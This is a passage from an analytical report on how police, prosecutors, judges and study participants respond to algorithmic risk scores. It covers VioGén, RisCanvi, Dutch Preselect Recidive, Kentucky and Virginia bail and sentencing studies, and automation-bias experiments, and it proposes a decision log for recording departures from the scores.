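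Overrides can introduce bias even when the reason for them sounds neutral. Steinhart warns that when officials override a low score because they cannot reach a parent, the children they detain may come mainly from poor or single-parent families in minority neighbourhoods. An officer with no prejudice could call a mother several times, fail to reach her because she is at work, and detain her low-risk child.

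Hamilton and colleagues make a stronger claim about Nebraska, that officers overrode scores where the tool was most accurate and made a poor prediction slightly worse. Among released youths, the AUC for a new offence was 0.44 where officers had left the score alone and 0.53 where they had overridden it. These figures cannot support that claim. An AUC of 0.53 is hardly better than guessing, and they did not measure how well the officers' own choices predicted reoffending. An override also changes what happens next, so a low-scoring boy sent home with an ankle monitor may stay out of trouble because of the monitor.

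The study also infers from AUCs that officers raised the scores of Black youths too often. Its tables don't include override rates by race, which would have been the direct check.

The study does show that the form itself predicted poorly. Among all youths released within three days, the AUC was 0.47 for a new offence and 0.43 for missing court. High-scoring youths came back with a new offence slightly less often (15%) than low-scoring ones (17%). Good judgment by officials may explain part of this, because the high-scoring youths released so soon were the ones whom officers or judges had decided to trust. But the AUC was still 0.49 for each outcome when the researchers added the youths who had been locked up for longer and followed them after their release.

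The points were probably a large part of the problem. Nebraska modelled its form on one from California and built it with little data on its own youths. When Hamilton and colleagues reweighted the items using Nebraska records and added age and sex, the AUC for predicting a new offence rose to 0.67 in cases they had set aside for testing. Until somebody corrects the points, an officer who always follows the form is no better than one who ignores it. Nebraska's officers followed the form in some cases and overrode it in others, but the override rate does not show whether they had noticed that the form was unreliable or had run out of shelter beds.

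### VioGén: 95% agreement among Spanish police

Spain has used VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The tool concerns adults and estimates the risk to a victim, but the police use it at an equally early stage. An officer answers questions about the case, and the computer adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. The officer can raise that level but not lower it, and then chooses from the protection measures linked to it.

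Officers using VioGén keep the risk level it calculates in about 95% of cases. *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), from the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, traces this figure to a 2014 study. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same rate. According to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), Eticas had only limited data, and critics object that VioGén's evaluators worked on it with the government. Officials repeated the 95% figure in a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). These figures may all come from the same measurement, and nobody has shown that it still holds.

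Eticas concludes from the 95% agreement rate that the system, in effect, decides which protection each woman receives. That follows only if officers would otherwise have chosen differently in many cases. The rate is also inflated because officers can raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a woman's score is too high is counted as agreeing. Officers also answer the questions themselves, so they can change an answer to get a different result, as some did in Nebraska.

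The Star reports that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. Eticas puts 45% of all cases at the lowest level alone, so many victims would come from the bottom two levels even if the risk there were well below average. The 55 deaths therefore do not prove that the tool ranks women badly. They also do not show that the police deferred to the computer. To establish that, someone would have to read the 55 files for facts that should have led an officer to raise the level.

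VioGén was still in use in 2024, and by then Spain's interior ministry had figures on how often the low levels were wrong. About 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score had reported further harm. The Dutch parliament never received such rates for the colours of Preselect Recidive.

### RisCanvi: agreement in Catalan prisons

RisCanvi estimates how likely adult prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. According to Euronews (2024), it rates 43 risk factors, such as education, past violence and addiction, and affected about 7,713 people in 2022. The Catalan justice department first intended it for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders, and later extended it to the general prison population.

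Prison professionals make the final assessment and may disagree with the algorithm's result. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation matches the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. They may have known a prisoner for years, so they have far more information than a police officer working at night. Their agreement could mean that they have checked the result against what they know and found it sound, or that they have stopped checking it.

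Martínez Cristóbal, in a legal article on both Spanish systems, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement. If he is right, agreement rates should be high, but they would also be high if the professionals and the algorithm reached the same view separately. The Catalan government continues to defend the tool. Ara's newspaper report *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* cites an external audit commissioned in 2023 that found the tool's predictions robust, and government sources who put its success rate at 75 to 80%, but neither the audit finding nor the success rate measures what the professionals add.

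### What 97% agreement can hide

Suppose that officials agree with a score in 97 of 100 cases. If they would have agreed with it in 85 of those cases without seeing it, there were 15 potential disagreements, and 12 of them disappeared once the officials saw the score. The score settled four fifths of the cases in which it could have made a difference. If A₀ is the agreement rate without the score and A₁ the rate with it, this share is

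(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The table keeps agreement at 97% and changes only what the officials would have done without the score.

| Agreement without the score | Potential disagreements per 100 cases | Settled in the score's favour | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 47 | 94% |
| 85% | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 95% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 97% | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The officials in the first row nearly copy the score. In the last row, the overall rate would have been the same without the score. VioGén's 95% could fit either pattern, because nobody has published what Spanish officers would decide without its score.

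The formula gives a net result. Some officials may react against a score and reject a conclusion they would have reached on their own. If officials did this in two of the 85 cases, the score must have changed officials' decisions in 14 of the 15 potential disagreements to bring the total to 97.

Some agreement is also due to chance. If a tool rates 90 of every 100 youths as low risk, and an official who never opens a file marks 90 of every 100 as low at random, the two will agree in about 82 cases. Statisticians can correct for chance, but the corrected figure still includes cases where the official and the tool agreed because both ratings reflected the same long record.

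Even the 12 cases that changed may not be mistakes. If the score was right in nine of them, the officials made better decisions by following it. The agreement rate alone does not distinguish those nine from cases of automation bias.

### A decision log for the ZSM meeting

The Dutch government's letters and answers to parliament contain no override or agreement rate for Preselect Recidive. They also contain no mention of the police or the prosecution service keeping a record of departures from the advice.

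Researchers might still recover part of the override and agreement record from the Child Protection Board's files, which hold both police scores and Ritax assessments. They could count how many youths with a medium or high score went on to Ritax. Many of those youths would have qualified on other grounds anyway, so the informative cases are those where the score was the only ground for further assessment. If nearly all of those youths got a Ritax assessment, officials either followed the advice almost every time or happened to agree with it, and researchers couldn't tell which from the old files.

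A log designed for the purpose could show whether officials weigh the score. The table shows what the log would need to record, with invented entries for the boy with the phone.

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Score, advice, version and time | Group 10, medium, assess further, 14:05 | Checking whether the colour was up to date |
| Facts behind the score, and any later changes | One theft, two registrations of his brother | Finding errors and adjusted inputs |
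| The official's own view before seeing the score | Halt, no further assessment | Measuring agreement without the score |
| Other grounds for assessment | None | Separating the score from the other rules |
| Options actually available | Halt has a place | Leaving out departures forced by a shortage |
| Final decision | Halt | Counting departures in each direction |
| Reasons, including reasons for agreeing | The brother explains the score, and school reports no problems | Judging whether the facts support the decision |
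| Who decided, and minutes spent | Prosecutor, six minutes | Spotting officials who never depart or have no time to |
| Age, sex and background | 15, boy, postcode area | Comparing how officials treat different groups |
| Later offences | None in three years | Testing the score and the official's own view |

American forms usually record the score, the decision, the reason for an override and the supervisor's signature. If officials must give a reason only when they depart from the score, those working late at night have an incentive to agree because it is quicker. Requiring a reason either way removes that incentive. Tired officials may then type "agree with score" each time, but it would be useful to know if they do.

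The third field matters most, because without it nobody can calculate how often officials who first disagreed with the score ended up following it. It is easy to collect. In Durham, custody officers made their own forecasts alongside the computer's. At the ZSM meeting, the screen could hide the colour until the prosecutor had entered a provisional choice, and then record whether she changed it. But entering a choice first may make her less willing to change it. To find out how officials behave when they see the colour from the start, a police force would have to compare them with officials who have no score at all.

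## Field comparisons: what changes when decision-makers receive a score

The Dutch government has cited no study that compares ZSM meetings with and without a risk score. American courts have provided similar comparisons, often by accident, because a state introduced a score on a fixed date or attached advice to it at a fixed cut-off. The defendants were mostly adults and the decisions were about jail or prison, but the judges were deciding real cases, and researchers can see what they did without the score.

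Counting decisions before and after a score is introduced can mislead. If officials start using a score in March and order fewer investigations by June, the score may be the reason, or the Board may have been short of investigators that spring. Researchers look for similar cases that the score did not affect and check whether decisions changed in those cases too.

### Kentucky: advice added to an existing score

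After an arrest, an American judge often has only minutes to decide whether the defendant must deposit money (money bail) to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The formula estimates whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011 a new policy required judges to consider the resulting risk class and recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

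The Intercept (2020) cites a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, which found that the share of people judges released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By early 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

The effect on releases from jail was smaller still. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that release rates would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. They rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Part of the gap between the 13-point change in judges' decisions and the four-point change in releases is probably due to defendants who would have paid bail. A defendant who can find $500 goes home whether or not the judge requires it.

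Stevenson studied the reform as a whole. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) asked whether the advice had an effect separate from that of the prediction behind it. Kentucky is a good place to test this because judges could already see the risk class before June 2011, and only the advice was new.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new advice, with high-risk cases, which did not. Any general rise in leniency that summer would also appear in the high-risk cases, so she could subtract it. Lenient decisions rose by 50% in relative terms in the cases with advice, equivalent to a rise from 30 cases in 100 to 45.

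She then looked only at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants just below the line resemble those just above it, but judges were advised to be lenient only with those below. Other things also changed at that line, so she subtracted the gap in judges' decisions before the reform from the gap afterwards. She estimated that the advice increased lenient decisions by around 40%.

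Some of this could have come from the risk class, since the reform required judges to consider it and a few had been ignoring it. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the class changes but the advice does not. She estimated that judges had already used the class in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she estimated that the advice itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for cases near the cut-off where the advice changes.

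Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for defendants who were obviously low risk because they were accused of a misdemeanour and had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. These easy cases are the most informative about how scores affect decisions, because a judge learns nothing from seeing the word "low".

Albright argues that the advice changed judges' decisions by reducing their exposure to blame. If a released man commits a robbery, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, and some of the criticism falls on the people who wrote it. A judge who responds for this reason has learned nothing about the defendant. She isn't showing automation bias either, because the facts in these easy cases supported the advice, and she may already have wanted to release such people.

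Preselect Recidive also attached advice to its score, and so does the count that replaced it. Albright's result suggests that officials may respond to "assess further" even when the score tells them nothing new. Protection from blame may work differently in the Netherlands, though. Officials there may want a green square to point to when they leave a boy alone, in case he later hurts somebody. They need little protection when they order an investigation, because that is already the cautious choice.

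In a second example, cited by Albright, a 2024 study by Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) fell by 50% after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing the recommendation. ICE officers may resemble the officials at a ZSM meeting more closely than judges do, because their employer has a policy on how to use the tool.

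Research by Stevenson and by Albright found that racial disparities grew after Kentucky's reform, largely because judges in different regions took up the advice to different degrees, as Stevenson and Doleac (2019) note in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, two counties might each have 100 low-risk defendants, with 90 white and 10 Black in the first and 50 of each in the second. Before the reform, judges in both counties grant lenient bail to 30% of these defendants, regardless of race. Afterwards, judges in the first county grant it to 50% and judges in the second to 35%. Across the two counties, the share receiving lenient bail rises from 30% to 45% for white defendants but only to 38% for Black defendants.

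Dutch officials could produce the same kind of gap if they followed the advice in one region but not in another. Auditors who checked the formula would find nothing wrong, because it would score every boy by the same rules.

### Virginia: the same score, one point apart

Virginia introduced two scores at sentencing. The first, used statewide from 2001, was for sex offenders and allowed longer sentences for those with high scores. The second, from 2002, covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, and was meant to keep the least risky quarter of them out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the judge saw a ticked box on the cover sheet recommending an alternative punishment, but could ignore the recommendation.

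Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below a cut-off with defendants just above it. One extra point makes little difference to how dangerous a defendant is, but it determines whether the recommendation box is ticked. If sentences change abruptly at the cut-off, the recommendation is the likely cause.

Comparing defendants just above and just below a cut-off fails if the person who fills in the form adjusts the points, as some of Nebraska's probation officers did with detention screening, because the defendants just below the cut-off would then be the ones the officer wanted to help. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this by looking for sudden differences in age, sex, race, criminal record and offence at the cut-offs, and found none.

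They also compared sentences before and after each score arrived, using offenders the scores did not cover to check for other changes. The table shows both sets of results. The second row for sex offenders covers only people convicted of rape.

| Comparison | Drug, larceny and fraud offenders | Sex offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off, against just below | 6 points more likely to be locked up, sentences about 23% longer | 6 points more likely to be locked up, sentences about 34% longer |
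| After the score arrived, against before | No net change | 5 points less likely to be locked up, sentences about 24% shorter |

The first row shows that judges, or prosecutors negotiating pleas with judges in mind, responded to the recommendation. In the second row, oddly, neither score had the effect the state wanted. The tick was meant to reduce imprisonment but did not. The score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended range, yet sentences for rape became shorter.

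Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded as much to a missing recommendation as to an actual one. A thief without a recommendation for leniency was no worse than before, but he now looked like someone the state had declined to recommend. Likewise, a rapist with no warning on his sheet looked comparatively safe. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protected them if an offender they had treated leniently later committed another crime.

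The same could happen to a boy with a green square. Formally, green meant only that the score gave no reason for further assessment. Officials used to seeing yellow and red might take it as a sign that all was well at home, which the police computer could not determine.

Virginia's judges shifted punishment from low scorers towards high scorers, which could in principle have reduced crime. A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that using an algorithm to decide on detention before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without detaining more people. In Virginia, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Stevenson and Doleac treat the rise cautiously and say only that they found no robust evidence of a fall. In the published version of their study (2024), they report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

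The simulation assumed that the algorithm would decide, but Virginia's judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment, and they appeared to use the score less over time. One possible reason is that the score gave them little useful information. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although the score still sorted many defendants into groups with higher and lower reoffending rates. Practical obstacles also mattered. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges are more willing to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offer an alternative, such as mental health treatment.

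### Leniency towards the young

Judges departed from Virginia's score most systematically when the defendant was young. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been locked up as an adult five or more times added only nine. Youth added so many points because young people reoffend more often. But judges have long regarded youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because an immature person is less to blame.

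Stevenson and Doleac calculated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Compared with older defendants, those under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences would have grown by 53%. The actual increases were four points and 12%, so judges prevented roughly three quarters of each increase by departing from the recommendations.

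This is good evidence that the judges did not simply copy the score, but we can't infer much from it about whether they were better at predicting. A judge may agree that a 20-year-old is likely to steal again and still think prison is wrong for him. Researchers who count her decision as a failed forecast misread it, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

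The result also weakens the claim that a score is harmless as long as a person makes the decision. These judges used their full authority and followed a strong tradition of leniency towards the young, but young defendants still fared worse relative to older ones than they had before judges received the score.

Whether officials would shield a minor in the same way depends on what the score recommends. In Virginia, a judge who felt sorry for a young man had to go against the score to spare him prison. At a ZSM meeting, a prosecutor who feels sorry for the boy with the stolen phone may welcome the yellow square, because further assessment could get him help. If she does, she has less reason to ask whether his brother's registrations justify prosecuting him.

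Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across Virginia, though they could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in the sentences of Black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities did grow in the courts where the recommendation had the most effect, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. That resembles selective adherence, although the judges may have known things about these defendants that were missing from the data.

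### Whether judges who override do better

To assess the quality of a judge's overrides, researchers need to know what would have happened if she had followed the score, but they can't observe some of those outcomes. If she overrides the score to jail a man, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. A judge can also reduce misconduct by releasing fewer people, which takes no skill at prediction.

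Angelova, Dobbie and Yang dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. Her choices should be compared with releasing the 80 defendants the algorithm rates as safest. She did better than the algorithm if more than 16 of those 80 would have missed court or been rearrested, and worse if fewer would have. Because the judge may have jailed some of those 80, the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They used courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that defendants jailed by a strict judge could be compared with similar defendants released by a lenient one.

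Some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who review the 2025 version of the study. These judges used helpful facts beyond the score and were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also looked beyond the score. They were more inclined to jail people with an address in another state, which may seem suspicious but is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

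With so few judges, the reasons are suggestive at best. But the study does show, as agreement records cannot, that human discretion over a score sometimes improves the decision and sometimes makes it worse, depending on who exercises it. An assurance that professionals add their own information is therefore not enough. At the ZSM meeting, a call to the boy's school might play the same role as the aggravating circumstances, and his sullen manner in the interview the same role as the out-of-state address.

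A Dutch version of this comparison would be easier in one respect, because most young suspects go home and researchers could see whether they reoffend, regardless of what officials decided. If a suspect did not reoffend, researchers would still have to work out whether a forecast of low risk was right or a programme had worked.

### Dane County: chance decides who gets the score

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which cases the judge would decide with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates pretrial risk from nine factors. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used the trial to study whether such recommendations help people make better decisions. They considered this question neglected compared with bias in the algorithms, which already had a large literature.

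Judges who received the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Researchers can compare this figure with what judges decided without seeing the recommendation, which they can't do with the agreement rates for VioGén or Nebraska's forms.

The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges made about the same share of errors with the score as without it, both in being too harsh with people who would have stayed out of trouble and in being too lenient with people who would not. The researchers also found no significant difference for men, women or racial groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call it the first field trial of its kind and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice.

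That conclusion is fair, but a null result in 1,891 cases does not rule out a modest effect. If each group had about 945 cases and the outcome occurred in 30% of them, a difference of less than four percentage points could not be distinguished from chance. For comparison, the total rise in releases after Kentucky's reform was four points. The score may also have improved as many decisions as it worsened, which would leave the error rates unchanged.

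In a 2025 analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges' unaided decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The PSA made more errors, in particular by recommending cash bail more often for people who would not have reoffended. If this is right, the tool's accuracy gave judges no reason to defer to it, so a judge who ignored it was not showing algorithm aversion. The result covers only one tool in one county, but it conflicts with the Dutch ministry's general claim that instruments predict better than professionals do.

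### When the recommendation is wrong

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this literature that judges rely too much on algorithms. They point to the frequent overrides and the declining use of Virginia's score. But averages can hide automation bias in particular cases. A judge who overrides half of all recommendations may still accept a wrong one because she doesn't notice the error. None of the studies so far singled out cases where the calculation was wrong.

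An older study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which Albright describes, examined sentencing guidelines, a simpler kind of worksheet that recommends a range of punishment. People sometimes miscalculated the range. The researchers compared sentences in those cases with sentences in similar cases where the range was correct, and found that mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges imposed.

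These judges knew the facts of the case and could have departed from the guidelines, yet their sentences still partly reflected clerical errors. A miscalculated risk score may have a smaller effect, because guidelines set out what the state considers a proper punishment and so carry more authority than a score. Even so, the finding makes it harder to dismiss a fault like the one in OXREC on the ground that a professional makes the final decision.

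### Reviews, and the shortage of evidence on minors

In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools. After agencies adopted a tool, the odds of being locked up were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but the first, if real, is not trivial. Where 40% of people had been locked up, it would lower the share to about 30%.

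The tools' apparent effect may not be real. More than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Agencies also rarely introduce a tool without making other changes. An American county that adopts a detention form because it wants to lock up fewer children may also open a shelter and change its arrest policy in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison will then include the effects of all three in its estimate for the form. In a 2024 review of 21 articles, Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but they also reported a lack of good studies.

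Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary gives no separate figures for minors, and the Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County comparisons all tested tools in the adult system. The Virginia result for defendants under 23 is the closest evidence here on how officials might use a score for a 15-year-old suspect, but those defendants had already been convicted and most were facing prison.

### From one judge to a meeting about a minor

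At a ZSM meeting, the boy with the phone faces several officials instead of one judge. A police officer may know that two registrations belong to a former tenant, and the Board may know the family. Such a group could catch an error that a judge alone would miss. It could also settle on the colour because everyone can agree on it. American bail and sentencing studies cannot show which of these happens, or how much protection from blame matters to people who already share responsibility for the decision.

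The stakes differ too. A judge who doubts a recommendation to lock somebody up knows that a mistake would take away the defendant's freedom. Ordering an assessment looks much milder, so officials may accept that advice with less thought, even though it can come with a decision to prosecute. The fading that researchers saw in Kentucky and Virginia may therefore be a poor guide to twelve years of Preselect Recidive. Judges in those states went back to habits they had formed before the reform, but many Dutch officials must have started work after 2013 and had no such habits.

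Other findings depend less on the setting. Advice can change decisions even when the prediction behind it adds no new information, and decision-makers can infer something from the absence of advice. Both are reasons to test the Dutch advice separately from the number beside it. Officials could do this with the present count by showing it with a recommendation in some regions and without one in others.

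The old Dutch records might also contain a natural experiment. Under the scoring rules, a girl with two types of incident was medium risk at 15 and low risk at 16. Researchers could compare such girls whom the police questioned in the weeks before their sixteenth birthday with those questioned in the weeks after. The two groups would be nearly the same age and have similar files, but only the younger girls would have had the yellow square for medium risk. If officials ordered many more assessments for the younger girls, the score was probably the cause.

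Officials might treat a 16-year-old differently for reasons other than the tool's colour rating. Girls with only one type of incident provide a check, because the tool rated them low risk both before and after their 16th birthday. If officials treated those girls differently once they turned 16, the rating could not be the cause, and researchers could subtract that difference, much as Albright did at Kentucky's cut-off.

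The delay in updating scores offers a second test. For up to three hours, the screen could show green for a summoned suspect whose new offence would turn him yellow. If the system recorded when officials opened it, researchers could find the boys whose cases were discussed before the update and compare them with similar boys whose scores were current. Officials knew about the new offence in both cases. If they still ordered fewer assessments for the boys with an outdated green square, they were trusting the displayed colour more than the information in the file.

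## Controlled experiments on automation bias

Preselect Recidive updated slowly, so officials sometimes saw an outdated colour. Experimenters can create the same situation deliberately by randomly assigning participants to read a case with a score, without one, or with a score that other facts in the file contradict.

Researchers could test for automation bias by giving 200 prosecutors the file on the boy with the stolen phone, with a note explaining that both housemate registrations belong to a former tenant. Half of the prosecutors would see a yellow square and half a green one. If 60 of the 100 who saw yellow ordered further assessment and only 30 of the 100 who saw green did, automation bias would have changed about 30 decisions per hundred, although everyone could tell from the note that yellow was a mistake. The researchers could measure this effect without knowing whether the boy ever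 steals again.

### Weight on advice

If participants give their answers as percentages, researchers can also measure how far a score moves them. They ask for an estimate, show the score and ask again. The *weight on advice* is the distance the participant moved, divided by the distance to the score:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

For example, a participant first gives the boy a 30% chance of reoffending, sees a score of 70% and settles on 50%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the score, so her weight is 0.5. A participant who ignores the score has a weight of 0, and one who copies it has a weight of 1.

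The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the score, and it exaggerates small changes of mind when the two are close. An average weight of 0.5 can also hide selective adherence.

Whether 0.5 is too much or too little depends on how good each forecaster is. Suppose the participant's estimates typically miss the true risk by 20 points and the score misses it by 10, and neither is too high or too low on average. If σ_H and σ_S are these typical errors and ρ is the correlation between them, the most accurate mixture gives the score a weight of

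(σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_S) / (σ_H² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Hσ_S)

With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the best weight on the score is 400/500, or 0.8, so a participant who gives it a weight of 0.5 relies on it too little. But a prosecutor and a police computer that use the same file will tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, the best weight is 1, which means she would do best to copy the score. A phone call to the boy's school can therefore help her more than rereading his police file, because it gives her a view whose errors differ from the computer's.

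### Lay people judging defendants

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 adult defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. Green and Chen randomly selected which participants also saw a risk score from a model with an AUC of 0.67. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew whether each had been rearrested or missed court.

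Participants earned more for better predictions. The reward for each prediction was

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court, and 0 if not. Someone who gave 50% for a defendant who stayed out of trouble earned 0.75 of the maximum, and someone who gave 0% earned all of it. Under this rule, participants do best by reporting what they really believe.

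Nobody in this experiment gave an estimate before seeing the score, so Green and Chen compared people who saw the score with people who didn't. If people without the score put a defendant at 30% on average, people with it put him at 45%, and the score was 70%, the average moved 15 of the 40 points towards the score, an influence of 0.375. Green and Chen left out 112 of the 500 defendants because the score was too close to the unaided average. This group measure suits the ZSM meeting better than the individual one, since officials there saw the colour without first having to commit to an estimate.

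Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their review that the score improved people's predictions, but participants who saw it still did worse than the score alone. They would have earned more by copying it. They could not judge the score's accuracy, and the more confident they were in their own performance, the worse they tended to do.

The score also affected Black and white defendants differently, although the model did not use race. When it suggested a higher risk, it raised participants' estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants. This is a relative difference, so an influence of 0.40 for white defendants would correspond to about 0.50 for Black defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was Black.

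Other lay participants seemed to pay little attention to advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice. Like an agreement rate, this figure means little unless we know how often participants had already agreed with the machine.

### Judges and the poor defendant

In a 2020 experiment, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 American judges to sentence an adult in a written case. They varied whether the defendant was poor or relatively well off, and whether the judge received risk information. The information made judges less likely to imprison the better-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one, opposite effects that an average could conceal.

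One possible explanation is that a score changes how a judge interprets the other facts. Without a score, she may treat poverty as a hardship that reduces the defendant's blame, but once she is thinking about future crime, it can look like a reason to expect reoffending. Similarly, a prosecutor who reads that a boy's father has lost his job might be lenient with the boy, but a yellow square could lead her to think that somebody should investigate his home.

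Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked whether scores lead people to prioritize reducing risk over the other aims of a decision. Participants who saw scores did become more averse to risk, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the NeurIPS abstract of a talk on their experiments. A score can therefore improve someone's prediction and still make their decision harsher, even if they never follow a recommendation.

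### Dutch decisions about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments about teachers' performance. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction about a teacher that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to computers as such. The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this result.

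The experiments compared advice from an algorithm with advice from an expert, so participants who trusted both too much would not count as showing automation bias. The results suggest that people do not give computers special authority, but not that they cope well with wrong advice. At a ZSM meeting, a mistaken remark from an experienced colleague might mislead the others just as easily as a wrong colour.

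In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, which suggests that selective adherence extends to any advice that fits a prejudice.

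The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who resemble the officials at a ZSM meeting more closely than the general public does. They showed neither automation bias on this measure nor selective adherence. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm to select whom to check. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

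That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Civil servants may always be more careful than the public, or they may have guessed the experiment's purpose and answered as they thought they should. If the scandal was the reason, the effect could fade as people forget it. The effect might also depend on how visible the prejudice is, since a minority surname on a teacher's file is an obvious warning, while a boy's housemate registrations look like neutral police data.

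### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) ran the experiment closest to a Dutch police station, reported in *Just like I thought*. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch street-level police officers in 2021, and 124 completed at least one of its three cases. After a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, the officer had to help close off the area and choose between two locations where the offenders might pass. An imitation AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations. None of the cases involved reoffending.

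The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which location they would favour. Officers said that cash machine robbers usually flee by car along the motorway, so the location near the motorway matched their professional view. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended that location or the other one, and whether it added a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete).

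| Average trust | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against the officers' usual view | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice in line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust advice that confirms what they already think and do not trust AI blindly. This wording is stronger than their results support. Officers trusted advice that contradicted their experience slightly less, by about 0.4 points after statistical adjustment, but still rated it well above 4, the middle of the scale.

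The effect on what officers did is harder to judge. Each extra point of trust in the advice was associated with about 28% higher odds of following it, so a 0.4-point gap in trust would make only a small difference. If half of the officers would follow advice that contradicted their view, about 52% would follow advice that fitted it. The real gap could be larger, since an officer who already prefers the motorway will choose it whatever he thinks of the computer, but he would then be following his own plan rather than the advice.

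Selten and colleagues included a group that received no recommendation, which would have shown how many officers the advice persuaded. They dropped this group from the analysis because it could not test the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell from the published results whether the officers weighed the advice.

Calling the pattern confirmation bias also goes too far. An officer who has seen ten robbers take the motorway has reason to doubt a system that sends him elsewhere, just as people have reason to doubt a witness who makes a surprising claim. His doubt is a bias only if his expectation is poor or he holds it too firmly. The experiment cannot show whether either is the case because neither location was the right answer.

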